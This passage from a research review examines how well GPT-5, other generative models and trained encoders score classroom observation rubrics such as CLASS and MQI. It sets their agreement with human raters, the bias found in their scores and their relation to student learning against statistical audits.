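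Fong and colleagues used GPT-5 through Perplexity and calibrated it with the CLASS manual and 16 transcripts. The model then scored the other 71 transcripts overnight on August 7, 2025. The team didn't compare these scores with those from an uncalibrated run, so it is unclear how much the example transcripts helped.

The domain-level correlation with human scores was 0.41 for Emotional Support, 0.12 for Classroom Organization and 0.20 for Instructional Support. Only the first was statistically significant. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the closest match on Instructional Support because so much of it depends on what the teacher says. They suggest that a transcript contains much of a teacher's warmth, while routines and behavior management depend more on movement and timing.

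The ranking of the three domains is uncertain. With 71 observations, the 95% confidence intervals for Emotional Support (about 0.20 to 0.59) and Instructional Support (about −0.04 to 0.41) overlap. Most classrooms also contributed more than one observation, which makes the uncertainty somewhat larger than these intervals indicate.

GPT-5 also scored Emotional Support lower than the human raters did, by 0.8 points on average. Suppose a funder required a score of 5 in that domain. If scores follow a normal distribution with the published averages and spreads, 81% of the observations would pass on the human scores and 31% on the model's. Adding 0.8 to every model score would raise the model's pass rate to 78% but wouldn't fix its errors on individual lessons. Of every 100 observations, the corrected scores would pass about 11 of the 19 that the raters failed and fail about 14 of the 81 that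 they passed.

### Why a kappa of 0.68 can mislead

Fong and colleagues describe the weighted kappa of 0.68 between GPT-5 and the human raters as moderate agreement and note that it meets the usual standard for CLASS. They report this single kappa for "the CLASS dimensions" but don't describe how they combined them. If they pooled all ten, as seems likely, the averages in the table below explain much of the result.

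Quadratic weighted kappa can also be written in terms of averages and spreads:

kappa = 2 × covariance / (raters' variance + model's variance + (difference between their averages)²)

The covariance measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The kappas in the last column of the table come from applying this formula to the published figures for each dimension, treating the rank correlations as ordinary ones. They are therefore estimates, not results that Fong and colleagues reported. For Negative Climate, a high score means little negativity.

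| CLASS dimension | Raters' average | GPT-5's average | Correlation | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Climate | 5.4 | 4.3 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Negative Climate (reversed) | 7.0 | 5.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Teacher Sensitivity | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Regard for Student Perspectives | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Behavior Management | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Productivity | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
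| Instructional Learning Formats | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Concept Development | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Quality of Feedback | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Language Modeling | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

No single dimension has an estimated kappa above 0.3, but the formula gives a kappa of 0.65 when all 710 pairs of scores are pooled. This is because both the raters and GPT-5 gave low scores for Concept Development and high scores for Productivity in nearly every classroom, and pooling adds these large differences between dimensions to the covariance. Of the pooled covariance of about 1.28, 1.14 reflects differences between the dimensions' averages and only 0.14 reflects differences between lessons. The pooled kappa is close enough to the published 0.68 to suggest that Fong and colleagues pooled the dimensions.

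Shuffling GPT-5's scores among lessons within each dimension would remove all information about particular teachers, but the pooled kappa would still be about 0.58. Most of the actual kappa of 0.68 therefore seems to come from GPT-5 matching the general pattern of kindergarten scores on CLASS, which it could have learned from the manual and the 16 calibration transcripts.

The human raters' kappas, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.86, may have the same flaw, since the study also describes them as based on dimension scores. If so, they don't show how well two raters agreed on a dimension such as Productivity, and readers can't tell how far the model's 0.03 falls below human agreement. The low correlation for Negative Climate means very little in any case, because the raters gave the top score to 63 of the 71 observations, leaving almost no variation for a model to predict.

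To get clear transcripts, Fong and colleagues favored classrooms with one teacher and audible talk, which excluded 83% of the recordings. They don't expect this to have affected the findings much, because they were studying scoring accuracy, not classroom quality. That seems too optimistic, since overlapping voices and poor sound would make a transcript, and therefore a score, less accurate. A kindergarten that recorded an ordinary morning with two adults in the room and relied on speech recognition would probably get less accurate scores.

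The study compared scores from single observation cycles, but CLASS scores normally average at least four cycles. Averaging would remove some of the noise from both the model's and the raters' scores and might raise the correlations between them.

### Adding sound, video and more models

Because transcripts omit so much of a lesson, several teams have also given their models the recording. Hou, Bühler and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality*, trained a model on the text, sound and images from 92 German lessons on quadratic equations. For each 16-minute segment, it predicted three scores from 1 to 4: whether students or the teacher led the talk, how demanding the teacher's questions were, and how deep the explanations went. The text contributed most, and adding sound improved the match with human scores.

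Hou and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.38 between the model and the average of two human raters, compared with 0.33 between the two raters themselves. Averaging raised the model's figure, because the average of two raters is steadier than either rater alone. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation here, a third person with the same skill would have had a kappa of about 0.40 with that average. The model was therefore about as good as one more trained rater, on three items where trained raters don't agree much.

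The same research group then studied many more aspects of teaching. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that models using text and audio were more reliable than human scores on 11 of 18 measures, including classroom discourse, clarity and drawing out students' thinking. The models still had trouble with what one researcher called the "more subtle, situational parts of classroom life". *Validating automated assessments of teaching effectiveness using multimodal data* (Fütterer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents automated scoring as a way around the bias and cost of older methods. But in a statement from Tübingen's LEAD Graduate School & Research Network, Tim Fütterer describes the goal as "private, individualized feedback" for teachers.

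Other teams use generative models to process the video. *ClassMind* (Qu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents analyze a full-length lesson recording, along with slides and lesson plans, and write feedback linked to particular moments. In the developers' tests, the system produced better feedback than a general-purpose video agent, and teachers who tried it found it useful and easy to use. These results don't show whether its scores would match those of trained raters, because a teacher can find a suggestion helpful even if the system would have rated the lesson two points away from a trained rater.

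A newer approach divides the scoring among several models. Fong and colleagues describe a 2026 pilot in Chinese preschools by Li and colleagues, in which separate language model agents transcribed the audio, put it in context and judged it against a rubric. The system worked 18 times as fast as human observers, but its rubric covered two subscales and required only a yes or no for each behavior. Deciding whether a teacher ever asked an open question is much easier than deciding whether her questioning deserves a 3 or a 5, so the speed advantage may not hold for CLASS or MQI.

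In *Validating AI-Generated Classroom Observations* (2026), researchers at the Universidad de los Andes in Chile tried an AI tool that analyzes classroom video using TEACH, the World Bank's observation instrument. A 2026 journal article with the same main title examined text-based systems and concluded that automated observation "cannot be treated as a uniform capability".

### Which items models score well

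The item-by-item results support that conclusion. Models do best when a short stretch of speech is enough to determine the score, such as whether a trainee in a simulator states the goal of the exercise. In ordinary lessons, they do moderately well on mathematical language. They do worse on items such as imprecise notation, where a rater must know what the teacher should have said. In the Hong Kong study, they did worse still on how smoothly the class ran, which people judge largely by watching.

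The other results vary between studies. GPT-3.5 had some success with Behavior Management and none with Positive Climate, while GPT-5 had the reverse. The two studies differed in language, in the children's ages and in how much of the rubric the model received, and both were small enough for chance to affect the results. Results for Quality of Feedback are just as uneven. In Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch's toddler classes, the best methods reached 0.35, above the 0.24 between human raters, but the models trained to score it in the NCTE lessons did hardly better than guessing the same score every time. A district can't assume that a product that scores an item well in one setting will do so in its own schools.

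Companies have released stronger models since August 2025, when GPT-5 was current, and these may well do better. But most of the weaknesses here don't obviously come from a lack of general ability. A more capable model still can't recover from a transcript what the transcriber couldn't hear, and it still has to learn how strictly raters apply a seven-point scale. Models that process sound and video well could pick up what transcripts miss, although adding video frames didn't help every model that Shen and colleagues tested on science lessons. More rated lessons might teach models how strictly to score.

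### Agreement for the wrong reasons

A model's scores can correlate with human scores even when the model doesn't use the evidence that the rubric calls for. Xu and colleagues removed everything the students said from the NCTE transcripts. For the item on students' explanations, the correlation with human scores was 0.35 without the students' words and 0.37 with them. They welcome this result because student speech is hard to record and requires consent, but it also means that the model was inferring the students' explanations from what the teacher said, perhaps from phrases such as "tell us why". A teacher who uses such phrases but gets one-word answers could therefore score too high, while one whose students explain things to each other unprompted could score too low.

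Asking a model for its reasons doesn't establish what its score was based on. Bueno and colleagues had each generative model list the ten sentences that mattered most to its score, then deleted them one at a time and had the model rescore the segment. If the list were accurate, the score should have changed. For Mistral Small, the most accurate of the nine, deleting all ten changed the score by an average of about 0.03 points. The largest Qwen3 model's score changed by about 0.4. The test is imperfect because deleting sentences also disrupts the conversation, but deleting random sentences of similar length had almost no effect on either model's score.

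Bueno and colleagues also used the statistical method SHAP to estimate how much each sentence raised or lowered a trained encoder model's score. The ten sentences SHAP ranked as most important typically had only one or two in common with a generative model's list. A teacher who wants to contest a score needs to know what produced it, and a fluent explanation from the model that gave the score may not identify this.

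Disagreement between the model and human raters is also hard to interpret. GPT-5 rated Concept Development 0.4 points higher than the Hong Kong raters did. Fong and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected teaching that the raters missed while watching for ten things at once, or that it may have credited talk that didn't deserve it. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone would have to re-rate the videos where the scores differed most, without knowing which score came from the model.

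## Statistical audits of model and human ratings

In *All that Glitters*, Hardy looked for ways to judge scores when nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. He tested human raters, encoder models and GPT models in six ways, which he calls concordance, confidence, validity, bias, fairness and helpfulness.

All the scores are for NCTE lessons, and the human scores come from the project's MQI raters. Hardy trained five encoder models on the project's ratings and tested them on whole lessons excluded from the training data. For the GPT models, he reused 7,660 ratings of 223 teachers that Wang and Demszky had collected from GPT-3.5 with three prompts. The GPT results therefore come from a 2023 model and cover only four MQI items: teacher explanations, imprecise language or notation, remediation of student errors, and students' questioning and reasoning. Hardy reversed the scale for imprecision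 so that a higher score is always better.

### Agreement about one lesson

Concordance measures how closely a rater's scores match those of a human rater who scored the same lesson. Hardy compared each rater with one randomly chosen human rater per lesson and repeated the draw 1,000 times to get confidence intervals.

On all 13 MQI items, the encoders correlated more strongly with human raters than the raters did with each other. For teacher explanations, the correlations were 0.46 for the encoders and 0.27 for the human raters. The encoders also had higher weighted kappa on all 13 items, but higher percentage agreement on only seven.

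The GPT models did worse than people on every item and every measure of agreement. In a longer 2024 preprint of the study, Hardy reports that the models gave the same remediation score as a human rater 16% of the time, while two human raters agreed 66% of the time. Picking 1, 2 or 3 at random would have matched a human rater a third of the time, and the models did worse than that because they gave so many 3s.

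Most published comparisons stop at this test. Hardy points out that someone who did so might conclude that the encoders were ready for use.

### Whether a score reflects the teacher

Hardy's confidence test uses the generalizability coefficient to check how much scores reflect lasting differences between teachers. The table compares this coefficient with the correlations from the concordance test. Wang and Demszky didn't collect GPT ratings for the last two items.

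| MQI item | Correlation with a human rater: people / encoders / GPT | Generalizability coefficient: people / encoders / GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher explanations | 0.27 / 0.46 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Imprecise language or notation | 0.28 / 0.41 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.15 / 0.08 |
| Remediation of student errors | 0.32 / 0.46 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Student questioning and reasoning | 0.29 / 0.39 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.09 / 0.00 |
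| Student explanations | 0.39 / 0.47 / – | 0.25 / 0.00 / – |
| Multiple solution methods | 0.47 / 0.52 / – | 0.13 / 0.37 / – |

For teacher explanations, the encoders went from well above human raters to zero. A model can match human raters on individual lessons and still provide no information about the teacher. Suppose every class in a district compares fractions on Monday and practices multiplication facts on Tuesday. If a model gives every Monday lesson a 2 and every Tuesday lesson a 1, its scores will correlate with those of human raters, who also hear more explaining on Mondays, but they won't distinguish a teacher who explains well from one who doesn't.

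Hardy suggests that the encoders had learned speech patterns that tend to accompany high observation scores in general, rather than good explanations. They also had no speaker labels, so they could not directly distinguish a teacher's explanation from a student's, which would explain their coefficient of zero on student explanations as well.

The encoders did better than people on eight of the 13 items, including the one on multiple solution methods. Across all items, the coefficients were 0.114 for people, 0.106 for the encoders and 0.007 for the GPT models. Differences between items accounted for more than 75% of the variation in human and encoder scores, because some practices are much rarer than others. The GPT models' scores hardly changed from one item to another.

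The zero coefficients are less certain than they look. Hardy set aside about a tenth of fewer than 1,600 transcripts for testing, so the encoder results come from roughly 150 lessons, and he gives no confidence intervals. The true coefficient for teacher explanations could be somewhat above zero, but a district would still have little reason to use those scores to compare teachers.

### Correcting for measurement error

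The validity test asks whether models and human raters respond to the same qualities in a teacher. A low correlation between them could mean that they don't, or it could mean that both sets of scores are too noisy for the relationship to show. Disattenuation is a correction that estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × model reliability)

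If human scores have a reliability of 0.50, model scores have a reliability of 0.72 and the observed correlation is 0.30, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.30 / √0.36, or 0.50. Even usable scores can contain enough noise to make a relationship look much weaker than it is.

Hardy used the generalizability coefficients as the reliabilities. For the observed correlation, he paired a human score for one lesson with a model score for a different lesson by the same teacher. The topic of a single lesson can't inflate this correlation the way it can inflate agreement between human and model scores of the same lesson.

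The correction becomes misleading when reliability is very low. For remediation, the human and encoder coefficients are 0.13 and 0.10, so the divisor is √0.013, or about 0.114, and the correction multiplies the observed correlation by almost nine. An observed correlation of 0.08 becomes 0.70, and one of 0.12 becomes 1.05, which exceeds the maximum possible correlation of 1. With 150 pairs of lessons, the 95% confidence interval around an observed 0.08 would run from about −0.08 to 0.24. After correction, it would run from about −0.7 to 2.1, which is too wide to be useful.

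Errors in the reliabilities also affect the corrected value. If the encoders' true coefficient for remediation were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the observed 0.08 would be corrected to 0.99. When a coefficient is zero, as it is for teacher explanations, the formula divides by zero and gives no result.

After correction, human raters' scores correlated at 1.0 with each other on all four items, and the encoders' correlations with human raters were mostly similar. Hardy cautions that a corrected value of 1.0 usually indicates that the errors weren't random and doesn't mean perfect agreement. He used a conservative method for the confidence intervals because low reliability can lead to overcorrection. The intervals for major mathematical errors and for developing generalizations were still very wide.

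The test is more useful for finding failures. The GPT models' corrected correlations stayed low, so noise doesn't explain their poor agreement with people. Hardy also concluded that the encoders' high agreement on teacher and student explanations may have been spurious. On multiple solution methods, the encoders rated each teacher far more consistently than human raters did, but their corrected correlation with people was lower than on most items. They may have been measuring some lasting feature of those classrooms other than the one the raters were scoring.

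Using two lessons doesn't remove every shared influence. Both lessons usually have the same students, and observers tend to rate teaching higher in higher-achieving classes. If a model does too, its scores will correlate with human scores across lessons, and the correction will make that correlation larger. A high corrected correlation could therefore mean that people and models share a bias.

### Separating a rater's severity from a teacher's skill

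Differences in severity between human raters account for 22.0% of the variation in scores for teacher explanations, compared with 11.7% for lasting differences between teachers. Hardy's bias test estimates each rater's severity with a three-layer statistical model called a hierarchical rater model.

At the top is each teacher's underlying skill, which the model assumes to follow a normal distribution. That skill, together with the difficulty of the item, determines how likely the teacher's lesson is to deserve a 1, 2 or 3. Finally, each rater turns the deserved score into an actual score, with some bias (negative for a severe rater, positive for a lenient one) and some inconsistency:

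probability of giving score k ∝ exp(−(k − deserved score − bias)² / (2 × inconsistency²))

If a lesson deserves a 2 and the rater has an inconsistency of 0.5 but no bias, the formula gives an 11% chance of a 1, a 79% chance of a 2 and an 11% chance of a 3 (percentages are rounded). If the rater has a bias of −0.5, the lesson is as likely to get a 1, the lowest score, as the 2 it deserves. Each has about a 50% chance, and a 3 has about a 1% chance.

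Nobody observes the deserved score directly, so the software estimates all three layers together by finding the values that best explain all the ratings. Severity better explains a rater's repeated 1s if other raters give the same lessons 2s, while weak teaching better explains them if every rater gives the teacher 1s. The software can also compare raters who never score the same lesson, through colleagues who have scored lessons in common with each of them. An organization could use the results to retrain an unusually harsh rater or adjust that rater's scores.

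The GPT models behaved very differently from the human raters on all four items. According to the preprint, the encoders matched or outperformed people on seven of the 13 items and did worse on two (major mathematical errors and developing generalizations). The results for the remaining four were unclear.

Hardy estimated the deserved scores from the human ratings, then held those scores fixed while estimating the models' biases. The human raters as a group therefore set the standard. This method can show that one rater is harsher than the others, but not that all of them are too harsh or misunderstand an item in the same way.

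### Ratings of Black and White teachers

Hardy's fairness test estimates two biases for each rater, one for Black teachers and one for White teachers. The difference between them is zero if the rater is fair, meaning that Black and White teachers who deserve the same score have the same chance of getting it. A negative difference means that the rater is harsher toward Black teachers.

The published paper gives an average difference of −0.62 in standardized units, so the figure doesn't mean that Black teachers scored 0.62 points lower on the three-point scale. The paper gives no confidence interval for the average and doesn't specify which raters it covers, although the surrounding discussion suggests the GPT models.

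Even a fairly small difference in bias would matter. Suppose a rater with an inconsistency of 0.5 has no bias when rating White teachers and a bias of −0.3 points when rating Black teachers. Under the hierarchical rater model, if a lesson deserves a 2, a White teacher has an 11% chance of getting a 1, and a Black teacher has a 30% chance.

In the preprint, Hardy reports that the GPT models scored Black teachers more harshly on most of the four items, though the result for teacher explanations was unclear. Their scores for Black teachers were also less concentrated around the middle of the scale, especially when the prompt asked for reasoning before the score. Hardy thinks the models may be sensitive to features of African American English, and he cites other research in which language models treated speakers of that dialect less favorably. He didn't test this explanation directly, for instance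 by rewriting a lesson in another dialect and having the models score it again.

Some human raters were biased too. One rated Black teachers much more harshly than White teachers on items that describe bad teaching, especially "lack of clarity". For that item, the MQI training has raters ask, "What, mathematically, was the teacher trying to say?" The answer depends on the rater's judgment, and Hardy notes that raters who are less familiar with African American English may find the question harder to answer. Under the rubric, raters also consider how long students were confused or off task, which may reflect classroom management more than mathematics.

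Overall, the encoders showed much less racial bias than the human raters. They did as well as people or better on 11 of the 13 items, and the result for the item on multiple solution methods was unclear. But on the item on developing generalizations, all five encoders were biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1% of the training scores for that item were 3s, so the models had very few examples of good work to learn from. Hardy suspects the models learned accidental features of those few lessons.

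About 22% of the 309 teachers in the NCTE sample, or roughly 68, were Black, and the encoders were tested on only a tenth of the lessons. Hardy plots 95% intervals for individual raters, but estimates from so few teachers can't establish how large a racial difference would be in another district.

The test also depends on the human ratings used as its standard. If most of the human raters undervalued Black teachers' lessons, the scores treated as deserved would be too low, and a model with the same bias would appear fair. The test also does not address who teaches which students. Even if a rater scored every lesson exactly as the rubric requires, Black teachers could still face the disadvantage that the Chicago researchers traced to the make-up of their classes.

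### A simulated human in the loop

Hardy's helpfulness test estimates how dependable ratings would be if an administrator's scores were combined with a model's. Hardy simulated an administrator who watches 15 minutes of a lesson while a model scores the full hour, and based the estimate on the variation already measured for people and models. This is a decision study like those that predict the benefit of adding observers, except that some of the raters are models.

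With the average of three encoders' ratings, one administrator who visited two lessons would get ratings as dependable as those from two administrators who each visited five different lessons. Two 15-minute visits would replace ten, cutting observation time from 150 minutes to 30, which is the 80% saving Hardy reports.

The saving depends on the item. The preprint reports that the encoders would help on eight of the 13, including remediation and imprecise language, but not on teacher explanations, student explanations or developing generalizations. Imprecise language is a good candidate for automation because it is so rare that an administrator who visits for 15 minutes will often miss it.

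Adding the GPT models' scores to human ratings would make the ratings less reliable. Suppose a human score has a reliability of 0.13, and a model's score varies just as much but is unrelated to the teacher or the human score. Averaging the two halves the reliability to 0.065, because the model's score adds noise and no information, so an administrator would do better to use the human score alone.

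The encoder result has a weakness that the arithmetic hides. Hardy's formula adds the lasting differences between teachers in the model's scores to those in the human scores and counts both as useful information:

dependability = lasting differences / (lasting differences + error)

If an encoder consistently gave higher scores to teachers who speak a certain way, that would count as a lasting difference between teachers and raise the predicted dependability without making the ratings more accurate. The 80% figure is therefore persuasive only for items where other evidence indicates that the model measures what the rubric describes.

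A simulation also cannot show how real administrators would behave. In Hardy's calculation, the model does not influence the administrator's score. In a school, a principal who saw a 1 on the screen might look for reasons to agree, or rely on the software and watch less carefully. Another might distrust the software and override its good scores along with its bad ones. A principal might also accept a low score for a teacher she already disliked and question the same score for a friend. Each of these behaviors would change the errors in the final ratings, and no analysis of existing scores can predict which would be most common.

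Hardy raises this problem in the preprint, citing research in which people worked poorly with AI systems. A trial could measure it by randomly assigning administrators to score the same lessons with or without the model's scores, and including some model scores that the researchers knew to be wrong. If administrators corrected few of those scores, human review would provide less protection than the simulation suggests.

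The estimated saving also covers only the time spent watching lessons, not the time needed to record and transcribe them, check the model's scores and deal with teachers' objections. Hardy trained the encoders on transcripts made by people, not by speech recognition software. He says schools shouldn't use the encoders in their current state, even with a human in the loop.

### Blind judgments of human and model coding

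Hardy's tests rely on human ratings to estimate the score a teacher deserves. Another approach is to have an independent expert choose between a human's work and a model's without knowing which is which. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues tried this in July 2026 on a related task, using 2,560 messages that educators had sent to an AI platform for schools.

Three trained people and five language models labeled the messages with a codebook of 72 labels, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A message could have several labels. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one person chose "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and another chose "Grading" and "Learning Standards Alignment", they shared one label out of three, for a similarity of 0.33.

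Pairs of human coders had an average similarity of 0.52, while human-model pairs averaged 0.30, so the models did worse by the usual standard. An expert with a doctorate in education and experience as a schoolteacher then judged 855 pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 human-model comparisons where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the person's labels 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the human share runs from 47.0% to 55.9%, so neither had a clear advantage.

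The average conceals large differences between models. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8% of decisive comparisons, though the interval (48.6% to 68.5%) includes an even split. The expert preferred GPT-4o in 39.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.3%, both significantly less than half. A school system therefore cannot tell from the average whether its own product matches trained human coders.

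For some labels, the human coders appear to have shared a mistake. They agreed fairly well on when to use "ELA Skills Development", which covers English language arts. But when a person and a model disagreed about that label, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses of it and only 30% of the humans'. Liu and colleagues think the human coders interpreted the label too narrowly. If so, judging a model by its agreement with them would penalize it for some correct labels.

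The expert sided with the human coders just as strongly on other labels. "Tiered Scaffolding" means giving students different amounts of support according to their level, and a coder often has to infer that purpose from a message that doesn't state it. The expert endorsed 86% of the disputed human uses of this label and 27% of the models'. Many MQI items require similar inferences, such as whether a teacher's question was meant to uncover a misconception or just to move the class along.

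These results are suggestive, but they come from one expert, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another might have sided with the human coders. The figures for individual labels are also rough, because the median label had only 18 disputed uses. Labeling a short message is much easier than rating a lesson, which involves assessing tone, movement and an hour of talk.

The same method could settle some of the disagreements between models and trained raters about lessons, but several experts would have to judge each lesson independently, and researchers would have to report how often the experts agreed. Trained raters often disagree about the same lesson, so a single expert's choice between a 1 and a 2 could be as unreliable as the scores in dispute.

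## Comparisons of model scores with student learning

Districts usually score teaching to help students learn more, but a model's agreement with expert raters doesn't guarantee that its scores are related to student learning. Hardy and Kim cite earlier research in which trained raters' CLASS scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with value-added measures, and their MQI scores 0.09. If a model's CLASS scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the raters' scores, about what the best encoder models achieved, the correlation between the model's scores and value-added measures could mathematically be anything from −0.63 to 0.86. It would be guaranteed to be positive only if the model's correlation with the raters were above 0.98.

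A model's scores can agree with raters' scores without predicting student learning, because raters respond to many things and only some of them raise achievement. For example, a rater might give a teacher credit both for lively discussion and for choosing a problem that exposes a misconception. A model that detects only the lively discussion will still agree with the rater fairly often. But if lively discussion does little for students' understanding of fractions, the model's scores won't predict their test results.

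### Kendall's tau

Hardy and Kim compared scores with learning using Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on order. For each pair of lessons, it checks whether the lesson with the higher score also has the teacher with the higher value-added:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a model scores three lessons by different teachers:

| Lesson | Model's score | Teacher's value-added |
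|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +4 |
| B | 4 | −1 |
| C | 6 | +2 |

The model and the value-added measure both put C above B, but the model scores A lowest, while A's teacher has the highest value-added. One pair is in the same order and two are in the opposite order, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33. A tau of 1 means every pair is in the same order, and 0 means equal numbers of pairs agree and disagree. The version Hardy and Kim used also adjusts for ties, which are common on a three-point scale.

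Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores, which makes sense because the gap between a 3 and a 4 may not mean the same thing to two raters. But tau is usually closer to zero than an ordinary correlation. If both measures are normally distributed, a tau of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19.

### Sixteen models and two targets

For their March 2026 paper, Hardy and Kim collected 103,148 scores from 16 generative models. They picked models that did well on public benchmarks, including one on knowledge of teaching, and added others for variety. They also included LearnLM, which Google developed for education.

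The models scored NCTE transcripts on the same seven items that Wang and Demszky had used for ChatGPT, with the same three kinds of prompt (plain, with more rubric detail, and with step-by-step reasoning). Hardy and Kim then compared the models' scores with the trained raters' scores for the same part of the lesson and with the teacher's value-added.

The models' scores agreed more with one another than with the experts' scores. Even two models' scores for different items tended to be more closely related than a model's and an expert's scores for the same item. A model may therefore be scoring the transcript as a whole, whichever item the prompt mentions.

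Some of this agreement among the models is unsurprising, because they all read the same transcripts while the raters watched video, and human scores contain a lot of noise. The agreement would be good if the models were all detecting effective teaching that the raters missed, so comparing their scores with student learning matters more than whether they agree.

The models did poorly in that comparison. The table shows tau with value-added for the trained raters and the average tau for the models. Hardy and Kim reversed the scale for imprecise language, so a higher score is better on every item.

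| Item | Trained raters | Generative models, after adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior Management | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Instructional Dialogue | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Imprecise language or notation | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Remediation of student errors | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Positive Climate | – | −0.14 |
| Teacher explanations | – | −0.21 |
| Student questioning and reasoning | – | −0.12 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because only the models' figures include adjustments for differences between classes, schools and districts. Still, all seven averages for the models are negative, and none of their 95% confidence intervals includes zero. The average across all items is −0.16. If there were no ties or corrections, a tau of that size would mean that in 58 of every 100 pairs of lessons, the model gave the higher score to the teacher whose students gained less.

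The raters' figures are positive but very small. For remediation, their 0.02 was lower than the 0.04 that Hardy and Kim got by always ranking the more experienced teacher higher, regardless of the lesson. The models did worse than the raters, but a district couldn't identify effective teachers from one human rating of remediation either.

Models whose scores were closer to the experts' scores did not track student learning more closely. Asking the models for their reasoning before the score didn't reliably help either. A company that tested its product only against trained raters could therefore improve its results without getting any better at identifying teachers whose students learn more.

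### Combining several models

Combining several models' answers is a common way to reduce error. Hardy and Kim first tried an average that gave more weight to models with higher scores on a benchmark of teaching knowledge. For example, if a model with a benchmark score of 0.9 rates a lesson 3 and a model with a benchmark score of 0.6 rates it 1, the weighted average is 2.2. For remediation, the median tau with value-added was about −0.15 for single models and −0.28 for the weighted average.

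They also analyzed just the cases where every model in a group gave the same score. For Behavior Management, these unanimous scores had a tau below −0.2 with value-added. This result doesn't describe all lessons, because those on which models agree may differ from the rest. But a busy principal would probably be least likely to check a score that three models agreed on.

Averaging several models' scores can make a negative correlation with learning stronger, because it reduces the random errors specific to each model, which weaken the correlation, and keeps what the models have in common. For example, if each model's scores have a correlation of −0.15 with learning and 0.5 with every other model's scores, the average of three models has a correlation of −0.18 with learning, and the average of a very large number has one of −0.21.

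Models also share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

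Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to rating a lesson. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This partly reflects human mistakes, since a person who rates a résumé too low makes both models appear too generous. Mistakes in value-added scores have the same effect when model errors are measured against them.

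In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Shared errors also limit how much voting can improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

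A district might therefore look for models that are as different as possible. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model wrongly flags 20 of every 100 competent teachers as weak. If their errors were independent, both models would flag 4 of those teachers. They would both flag about 10 if the correlation were 0.36, and about 8 if it were 0.26. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower the number to about 7, so in this example using more accurate models helps more than using models whose errors are less correlated.

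Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, estimating each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are the averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%). With another method of reading the internal activity, the share was higher for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

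Judging factual claims is much simpler than judging teaching, so these percentages won't apply to classrooms. But they suggest that a district shouldn't treat a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

### Changing the model or the prompt

Hardy and Kim also estimated how much a developer could gain by choosing another model or rewriting the prompt. They put the model scores and value-added on a common scale, subtracted one from the other and squared the difference. They then divided the variation in these squared errors among its sources, much as generalizability theory divides the variation in human scores. The main sources were:

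| Source of variation in error | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | 0.07 |
| Choice of prompt | 0.02 |
| Item, transcript segment, and the two in combination | 0.14 |
| Particular models on particular items in particular segments | 0.19 |
| Particular models with particular prompts on particular segments | 0.14 |
| Everything left over | 0.24 |

These are median estimates and omit some smaller sources, so they don't add up to 1. The paper's main text gives lower figures for the first two, 4.8% and 1.0%.

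Changing the model or the prompt helps little because no choice was much better than the others across all the items and lessons. Hardy and Kim estimate that these choices reliably account for 15% of the error. This figure is the sum of the table's first two rows and the effects of combining them with each other and with particular items.

The 0.19 and 0.14 in the table also involve the model, but a developer can't easily use them. They show that one model did better on Ms. Lopez's lesson about decimals and another did better on Mr. Shah's lesson about area, and nobody would know in advance which model to use for a new lesson.

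The estimate for prompts is very uncertain because the study included only three kinds. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.58, compared with 0.02 to 0.18 for models. Hardy and Kim interpret the long upper tail as a sign that some prompts occasionally add a lot of error. They doubt that an untested prompt would bring a large improvement, but the study tested too few kinds to rule it out.

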